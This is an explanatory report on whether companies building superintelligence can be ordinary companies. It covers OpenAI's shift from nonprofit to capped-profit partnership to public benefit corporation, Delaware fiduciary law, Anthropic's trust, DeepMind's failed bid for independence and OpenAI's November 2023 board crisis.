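# Whether a company developing superintelligence can be an ordinary company

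## What OpenAI said and what makes a company ordinary

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since October 2025 a for-profit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI PBC), has run its business, and a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints that corporation's directors. The company's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which, TIME reported, OpenAI has historically defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Beyond AGI, it aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most or all domains. At Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the directors. In an ordinary company, by contrast, stockholders elect the directors, who manage it for the stockholders' financial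 benefit. AI companies, their critics and state officials have argued for years over whether a business trying to build superintelligence can be an ordinary company, and whether structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrain it any better.

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections*, "Given the possibilities of our work, OpenAI cannot be a normal company" (Altman, 2025).

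The sentence comes from a personal essay, dated to January 5 by VentureBeat (2025), that marked ChatGPT's second birthday. Most of the essay is about OpenAI's past. Altman recounts how the board fired him in November 2023, which he calls "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He admits that the founders had no idea they would have to build a product company or would need "such a crazy amount of capital". He then writes that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI and is beginning to aim past it, at superintelligence. He expects that within a few years everyone will see how much it matters to act with great care while still spreading the benefits widely. The remark about a normal company comes next, followed by one last line.

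Altman gave the size of what might happen as his reason, but he did not define a normal company or name anything that OpenAI would do and a normal company would not. He uses the phrase once more in the essay, comparing the previous two years to "a decade at a normal company", but only to say that things moved fast. His confidence about the technology has if anything grown since. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), published that December, he called it almost certain that the company would build superintelligence within another decade.

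Four months after *Reflections*, Altman returned to the theme in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published on May 5 with a note from its chairman, Bret Taylor. The letter begins, "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." OpenAI had spent months on a plan to turn itself into a for-profit business, as Fortune (2025) reported, but was now announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Later in the letter, Altman wrote that OpenAI was nonetheless moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

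The two statements are compatible. From 2019 OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn and assigned the excess to the nonprofit, an arrangement known as capped profit. Different investors had claims on different slices of the future profits, which the columnist Levine (2025) set out to explain simply in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. Altman wrote in his letter that OpenAI was dropping the caps because they made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but less sense in a world with many. The division of the money became normal, since stock would replace the capped claims and each share would gain in proportion to the company's value. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the directors. Still, it is odd that Altman announced the company would never be normal in the same letter where he defended its new corporate form partly by calling it "the standard for-profit structure"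 among other AGI laboratories.

### Purpose, duties and control

Altman's claim could be about the company's purpose, its directors' legal duties, or who has the power to stop it. A company can be unusual in one of these respects and ordinary in the others.

Purpose is the easiest of them to claim. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of three developers and finds them nearly interchangeable. OpenAI professes a primary duty to humanity, Anthropic's charter refers to humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind promises to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. If a benevolent mission were enough to make a company abnormal, Alphabet would qualify, and the word would no longer separate unusual companies from ordinary ones. Lévesque also concludes that all of these companies,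 whatever their legal form, end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest. Because that is a claim about conduct, it has to be checked against each company's record.

Legal duties are firmer, because they determine what directors must consider when safety and profit conflict, and what a court could later hold against them. Control is firmer still, because it lies with identifiable people who can dismiss the directors or the chief executive, or halt the release of a model, even when everyone with money in the company would prefer to continue.

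The January 2025 sentence, read alone, supports only a claim about purpose. The May letter adds a promise that the nonprofit will keep control. By October 2026 Altman was openly relying on that control. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reported an interview with Vanity Fair in which he said that OpenAI would still be governed by a nonprofit after a stock market listing, and would warn anyone buying its shares that "we are going to put the mission first". Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the share price dropped, he answered, "Then it falls." He also said OpenAI was prepared to grow revenue more slowly than it could. The worth of a chief executive's statements about his own future conduct depends on who could hold him, or his successor, to them, and judging that requires knowing how corporations work by default.

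### How an ordinary Delaware corporation works

OpenAI PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate law governs them. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter (formally its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. The *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business under the board's management or direction. The board also hires and fires executives, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the state's corporate law. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director with or without cause. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where stockholders need cause.

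Money buys votes, votes choose directors, and directors choose the chief executive. Employees, customers and the public have no place in that chain.

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and carefully. Loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests and to keep their own interests out of their decisions. It also forbids them to break the law for profit. Care requires them to gather the material information and read it critically. Courts intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, and a charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

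Will (2026), in *Back to Basics*, says the purpose of directors' two duties is to create long-term, sustainable value for stockholders. Lori Will is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, where most disputes over those duties end up, and she was addressing a symposium of corporate lawyers. She said the interests of employees, customers or the environment can be "a means, but not an end". Her reason is accountability. A board that could justify any decision by pointing to one group or another would be accountable to no one, because a director accused of hurting stockholders could always reply that somebody else had gained. In her view, protecting everybody else is the job of environmental, labor and consumer law, and directors pursue value within the limits those laws set. The claim that an ordinary company under strict AI regulation would do as well as an exotic one is a version of her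 argument.

A case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how far the principle reaches. James McRitchie sued the company's directors, arguing that most stockholders own shares in many companies and therefore want a healthy economy, so directors fail them by raising Meta's profits in ways that damage society. His complaint drew on press reports of internal Meta research that linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems. It also contrasted $5 billion of safety spending with $44 billion of share buybacks in 2021. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, assumed that the allegations were true but dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to their own company's stockholders as investors in that company. Laster wrote that McRitchie had described an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others and does not bear itself. Pollution is the classic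 example, and the usual remedies are regulation and taxes. Most of the harm from a disaster caused by an AI system would be an externality too. Laster did point to one other option, which is that Delaware lets a company's founders rewrite its directors' duties in the charter.

An ordinary board still does not have to ship a dangerous product, because under the business judgment rule courts presume that directors have done their duty. If the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, the court will not ask whether they chose well. Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company delays a new model for six months because its testers are worried, and the delay costs a billion dollars in sales. A stockholder sues. The directors answer that an accident would have brought lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customers, and that they were protecting the company's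 long-term value. They would almost certainly win. They would get into trouble only if they announced that the delay was bad for stockholders even in the long run and that they had chosen it anyway for humanity's sake.

The rule would protect a board just as well if it heard the same warnings, discussed them properly and released the model the next day, provided it broke no law. *Reinforcing the shield*, a review of recent Delaware decisions by the law firm Kennedys, reports that the state is becoming friendlier to directors and that a new statute, Senate Bill 21, widens the rule's reach and narrows stockholders' right to inspect company records.

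The duties of an ordinary company's directors therefore constrain them less than non-lawyers tend to assume. Elections put more pressure on them, because stockholders may replace directors who keep giving up revenue, even if those directors never lose a lawsuit.

Even that pressure depends on who holds the votes. At the time of the lawsuit, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's stock but controlled the company outright, because his special shares carried ten votes each. Concentrated control is therefore not unusual in the technology industry, but giving it to someone whose job is to care about something other than the value of the shares would be.

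### The alternatives: charity, public benefit corporation, purpose trust

A charity differs most from the ordinary model because it has no stockholders or other owners. It may not pay out its surplus to the people who run it. Delaware charities are usually nonstock corporations, so the Delaware Code's rules on stockholder elections do not apply to them. Some have members who vote, while in many others the sitting directors choose their successors. Without investors, a charity's board avoids their pressure, but it also lacks the people who would normally notice and object when a board goes wrong.

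A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on behalf of the public and can take their directors to court, which members of the public generally cannot do. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to free its business from the nonprofit, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general and urged them to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). OpenAI changed course less than two weeks later, and credited talks with both offices and what it had heard from civic leaders. Still, an attorney general is an elected or appointed official with many other cases, who decides which ones to pursue and how hard.

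The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a much milder departure. Delaware has offered it since August 1, 2013, according to H2O's open law casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose stockholders elect the board and collect the profits, as they would anywhere else. A handful of provisions in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter set it apart.

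The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must then run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the named benefit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission", but the statute only requires directors to balance the mission with the other two interests, and it sets no weights for the three. A charter can add stricter terms.

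The test of whether directors have balanced properly is also lenient. A decision passes if it is informed and disinterested, and if at least some person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of it. This is close to the business judgment rule, but with more interests considered. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, and a charter can shield directors from damages for anything short of those. A successful plaintiff might well get an order changing the company's course but no damages from its directors.

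The form thus mainly permits directors of a PBC to turn down profit for the sake of outsiders and openly give that as the reason, which the board in the example above could not do. It does not require them to. Will's warning about boards that answer to everyone was aimed at proposals to loosen ordinary corporate law, but it applies here with some force, because a competent board that weighs three interests with no ranking among them can defend nearly any decision, including a greedy one.

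The reporting rules do little more to constrain a PBC. At least every two years, it must give its stockholders a statement covering its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about how it has done, and an overall assessment. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outside body check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. Charities routinely disclose more. When the programmer Willison (2026) looked for Anthropic's equivalent of the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings, he found that PBCs don't make such filings. He instead read copies of Anthropic's charter that someone else had obtained from the State of Delaware.

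The right to sue is narrower still. Only stockholders can bring a case over the balancing duty, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI said the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the end of October 2025, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion and a 2% holding at about $10 billion. Apart from the Foundation, Microsoft could meet that threshold alone with its stake of roughly 27%, and a few of the largest investors might. Small holders would have to band together. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not list in 2026, so the 2% threshold has continued to apply. If OpenAI does list, the threshold will fall to $2 million, and many more investors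 will be able to sue over neglect of the mission, even though people usually worry that the stock market will push a company with a mission toward profit. Those investors could also sue over neglect of their own interests.

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but nobody can sue over it without first assembling the minimum shareholding. Directors also owe no duty to people because of their interest in the public benefit or because the company's actions affect them, so those people have no duty to enforce. There is a sensible case for drafting the law this way, since a duty owed to everyone on Earth would let anyone challenge any product decision. But it leaves enforcement to investors, who have the least reason of any group to want less profit.

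A purpose trust addresses the problem through control. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. In a purpose trust, the trustees manage property to achieve a stated aim rather than for particular people. Courts in the English tradition long refused to recognize these trusts unless the aim was charitable, reasoning that nobody could enforce them. Delaware now permits them by statute, and the document that creates the trust can name someone to enforce it.

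Such a trust holds stock in a company rather than running it. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore create a class of shares that has hardly any economic value but elects most of the board, and give it to trustees who gain nothing when profits rise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. The OpenAI Foundation also controls OpenAI PBC through special voting rights, although it has a very large financial stake too. Neither company needed new legislation for this, and venture capitalists routinely use the same provision to secure board seats for themselves.

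### Four questions for any structure

Since companies can combine these forms, and the labels reveal little by themselves, it helps to put the same questions to each arrangement.

1. Who appoints the directors, and who can remove them? A power of appointment restrains a company only if the people who hold it are independent of those they appoint. Overseers who seat themselves on the company's board are supervising their own work.

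2. What must the directors weigh? The thing to look for is a ranking. A duty to balance safety against returns leaves the outcome to the board, whereas a duty to put safety first in some class of decisions gives a court, or a dissenting director, something definite to point to.

3. Who can enforce it? An enforcer needs legal standing, enough information to know that something is wrong, and a motive to act. Large investors in a PBC have the standing and perhaps the information. The public has the motive. An attorney general has standing over a charity, but usually learns what the charity and its critics choose to bring forward.

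4. Who can change the rules? Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, a board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock can together rewrite almost anything in a charter, the corporate purpose included. The PBC provisions set no higher bar for dropping the public benefit. In a nonstock corporation, the usual form for a charity, a majority of the governing body can amend the charter alone unless the charter requires a vote of members. Changes of wording do happen. Anthropic's charter of 2021, as Willison found, committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions substitute humanity's "long-term benefit". Founders who want their rules to last have two main tools. They can require a supermajority, and then only the same supermajority can repeal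 the requirement. Or they can put the crucial power in a separate class of stock, whose holders get their own vote on any amendment that would weaken it. With the second tool, the rules last only as long as those holders are willing to say no.

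## 2015 to 2021: nonprofit control and capped profits at OpenAI, and DeepMind's attempt at independence

OpenAI began without investors. It announced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever was research director.

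The founders' case against a company was only a few lines long. They argued that human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could predict when it would come within reach. When it did, they wanted a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". A laboratory that owed investors a return would have a second goal competing with that one. The founders never said which decisions a company would get wrong, but their promises suggest some. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, while a company would have reason to keep both to itself. OpenAI would also try to spread AI as broadly and evenly as possible. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, quoted the end of that promise as "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

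OpenAI went further in its application for tax exemption, writing that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to *THE ULTIMATE OBJECTIVE IS TO MAKE AI SELF-AWARE & AUTONOMOUS* (2024), a repost of an Associated Press story.

The backers had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of them from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave it computing credits and discounts. This was plenty while OpenAI believed that progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. But the most advanced systems needed more and more computing power, and by 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI,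 about seventy times what it had received in cash donations.

The cost of computing was decisive only because OpenAI had already decided, in its 2018 Charter, that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI itself. A charity that wanted AI to go well could have stayed small and studied safety, or lobbied governments, but the Charter held that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The search for capital more or less followed from that premise, though anyone who doubts the premise will see the end of the pure nonprofit as something OpenAI chose.

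### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

The Charter is a short statement of principles, best known for the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity can't go to court, so the sentence gave no one new power to enforce that duty. Its legal force came from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which commit the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and rule out private gain. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the 2025 appeal to the attorneys general, relies on the articles for that reason.

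OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. No ordinary company would make this promise. OpenAI made it because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with no time for adequate safety precautions. It would agree the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

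For the board of an ordinary company, this would mean handing the business to a competitor just as it was about to become most valuable. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it openly repeated that it was willing to merge with such a project even if the investors got nothing.

The promise is a weak restraint, though. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and whether that rival is close, and nobody outside the company can invoke the clause. Two laboratories that made the same promise but considered each other reckless could both keep racing without breaking it. The clause also covers only a careful rival, so it would not restrain OpenAI if the leading project were careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

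The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but OpenAI had published new guiding principles that April. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* found them vaguer than the Charter, in which OpenAI repeatedly wrote "we will" and "we commit". OpenAI tended to offer suggestions to the whole industry in the newer document.

### The partnership of 2019

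In March 2019, OpenAI wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, so it designed one (OpenAI, 2019). The new business, OpenAI LP, had about 100 staff and was a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners put in money but stay out of management. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the partnership, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

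Investors gained no vote on the nonprofit's board, however much they put in. They also signed agreements that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed terms like this in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork.

That is a ranking, which public benefit corporation law does not provide. The ranking seems to have been strict. When OpenAI argued in 2024 for replacing the structure, one of its complaints was that the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission.

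The board that held this power had eight members in March 2019, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at once. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including every decision about payouts.

These rules deal well with a director who would personally get richer, but less well with other loyalties. A director whose career depended on the company's success could vote on anything so long as he held no stake. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the investors. The foundation's returns would not have enriched him, but he had a reason to want the investment to do well. The rules also applied only if somebody noticed a conflict. Paying investors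 a dividend obviously involves one, but whether to release a new model in March or September may look like a technical question even when a funding round depends on it.

OpenAI added further layers beneath the partnership. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explained on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the partnership created an operating company, OpenAI LLC, and that Microsoft invested at that level. OpenAI's website described Microsoft as a minority owner until December 2023, when OpenAI corrected this and wrote that Microsoft had only a profits interest, a claim on part of the profits without ownership of the company. Chan Loui thought that inquiries from competition authorities had prompted the change.

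The operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. It said that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Companies often warn investors that they may lose everything, but this warning was unusual because the loss could result from a deliberate decision by a board that was doing its job.

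### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, as a multiple of the sum invested, and set it at 100 for the first round.

Under a 100-fold cap, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits would otherwise be $5 billion, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion. If the share is $900 million, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing from that investment. In general, an investor who puts in *I* under a cap multiple *m*, and whose uncapped share would be *E*, receives the smaller of *E* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit receives the rest.

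TechCrunch pointed out at the time how much investors could make before the cap applied, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 magazine article by Hodson, reports that early investors in DeepMind, including the billionaire Peter Thiel, earned a 5,000% return when Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014. That is a little over fifty times their money, so a 100-fold cap would not have reduced their return even in one of the most celebrated AI deals of its decade.

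OpenAI defended the 100-fold cap by saying that if it built AGI, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and employees, and the surplus would belong to the nonprofit. On that assumption, the cap was a serious attempt to keep a few early investors from owning a large share of the world's wealth. It would have almost no effect if OpenAI became only a very successful technology company.

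The cap also did little for safety. An investor whose returns are below the cap gains from extra profit just as an ordinary company's stockholder does, and will push for it just as hard. The cap removes that motive only for returns above it, which makes a reckless bet on an enormous payoff less attractive. Even then, the nonprofit still gains from more profit, and its directors were the people who were supposed to restrain the company.

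OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was already in single digits, apparently for new investments. Two years later, however, The Economist reported that a new rule would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in just under four years and pass 600 in ten. The increase had little time to matter because OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, but it shows that a cap is a weak limit if the company and its investors can agree to raise it. The public was meant to benefit from profits above the cap, but only the nonprofit represented it in those negotiations.

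### Microsoft's billion

The first round raised over $100 million. In July 2019, four months after announcing the capped-profit partnership, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercializing technology, and to develop supercomputing systems with it (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a way to extend Azure, its cloud business. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that some of the billion might return to Microsoft as payment for computing, and that OpenAI had an option, but no obligation, to license its work to Microsoft.

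OpenAI would license only "pre-AGI technologies", and its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explained that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. On paper, a handful of directors could therefore cut off one of the world's largest companies from the most valuable technology it had paid for by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

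To use the power, the directors would have had to antagonize Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, over a definition that reasonable people could dispute. Microsoft probably gave up little by agreeing to the clause in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. As the models improved, the clause became more valuable to OpenAI and more irritating to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

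OpenAI's plans for products changed much sooner. In March 2019 it believed it could create the most value by working exclusively on new technology, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. In July it acknowledged that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but it did not want to change its focus. By 2020 it was building one. It later said that it had to raise more capital, and so had to show that the technology could bring in revenue before AGI. In its tax filings it still described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found the phrase in every filing up to the one for 2023.

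No investor had the power to order that first product, and none needed it. OpenAI had written its rules before the large investments arrived, so it could present them as conditions of investing, and investors accepted terms they would not have accepted from an ordinary company. But those rules governed money OpenAI already had, while its next steps depended on raising more, and potential investors could ask for whatever they liked. Lévesque argues that financial interests influence every AI developer because the cost of training and running AI systems forces them all to keep raising funds. OpenAI's first two years as a partnership fit her account well. A nonprofit board can refuse some of its investors' demands, but not very many if it has already decided that the laboratory must stay at the frontier.

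OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and this power did not depend on the next funding round. The board first used it in November 2023, when it removed Altman and took him back within days.

### DeepMind's seven years of negotiation

DeepMind did things in the opposite order. It sold itself first and spent the following years trying to get a structure of its own.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Hodson, who drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reported that Hassabis did not need to sell the company, because it had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Google offered far more money and computing power, and it bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014.

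Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating safeguards. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Another said that all three founders sat on the panel. Neither company published the members' names, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so outsiders could not check how it worked or whether the panel ever decided anything.

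The agreement resembles the AGI clause that OpenAI later negotiated with Microsoft. Both laboratories reserved AGI for themselves and gave the funder wide rights over whatever came before it. The reserved power did not cover decisions made before anyone agreed that AGI existed, which are most of a laboratory's decisions and include those about products and customers. The trade must still have looked good to people who cared about AGI above all. DeepMind's health division was an early example of what the reserved power left out. DeepMind had set it up in 2016 under Suleyman, with an independent review panel, and had signed agreements with four large hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google announced a health division of its own. Hodson wrote that Google had interfered little until then, but that the episode raised doubts about how long DeepMind's independence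 could last.

By then the founders wanted more than a contract, and DeepMind's senior managers had been asking for an independent legal structure for years. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reports this in extracts from the Wall Street Journal article that revealed the negotiations in May 2021. One idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because the founders thought that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Another, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, was a partial spin-out, in which DeepMind would have separated from Google but Google would have kept part of it.

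DeepMind had some leverage because many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought its owner good publicity, especially in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic.

DeepMind's finances weakened its bargaining position. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Google, as sole shareholder, could wait out a dispute. Hassabis could threaten to leave, but he would then have had to find someone else to cover losses like these, and anyone who could afford to would have wanted something in return.

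In late April 2021 Google called off the talks on a more autonomous structure for DeepMind, and Hassabis told staff on a video call. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This was close to Google reviewing itself, more so than with the panel Hodson's source had described, which included three founders.

Google seems to have had little reason to agree. It had bought DeepMind and covered years of its losses, and DeepMind was now asking it to give up control. Alphabet's directors might have justified giving it away to stockholders by arguing that the researchers would otherwise leave, but they had no obligation to try.

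Google's ownership also protected DeepMind from the market, an advantage that critics of the outcome tend to overlook. In 2020 OpenAI, which had an independent board, was building a product because it needed to impress investors. DeepMind could continue doing research because Google could easily absorb a loss of £282 million, though a wealthy parent can provide this protection only for as long as it wants to.

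In April 2023, about two years after DeepMind's attempt at independence failed, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. ChatGPT was drawing attention and users to OpenAI, and Google wanted to speed up its own AI work. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Alphabet's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis, who had failed to get a separate structure for DeepMind, now ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind. This was a much larger job, with influence over all of Google's most advanced AI.

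That kind of influence lasts only as long as the person holds the job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from the same year, discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to the commentary, Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. The 2014 safeguards were a contract between Google and DeepMind, which Google owned once the sale closed.

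## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates its chief executive

OpenAI's directors had the independence that DeepMind's founders failed to win. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of them used it to dismiss Sam Altman. By Tuesday night they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four were giving up their seats.

Much of what outsiders know about those five days comes from hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and sworn testimony made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

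### From Friday to Tuesday

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever later testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but had considered it unfeasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever and the three outside directors held four of the six votes.

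On Thursday evening the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reported that Murati gave the news to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard it.

At noon Pacific time, the directors told Altman that he was dismissed, and they published their decision immediately. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors did not say what he had been less than candid about, or whether it concerned safety. They removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki.

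Altman spent the weekend at his house in San Francisco, where he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker investigation that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #16*. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to support Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and replace their unvested equity.

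On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, as Robison (2023) reported. PYMNTS reported that Shear thought the process that led to the dismissal had seriously damaged trust, and that he made investigating it one of his first tasks.

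By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported that they wanted every director to resign, two new lead independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and Brockman to be reinstated. Otherwise they might join Microsoft's new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, also signed the letter and apologized publicly. The other three still opposed Altman's return and were willing to risk the resignations. Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's customers were talking to its rivals, and venture capitalists who had invested in it were looking for grounds to sue.

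The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the deal could have closed the following month but was now in doubt. As soon as Altman returned, the deal was again expected to go ahead, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark).

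Under a settlement reached on Tuesday, Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would regain his seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chairman, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In messages to the staff, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

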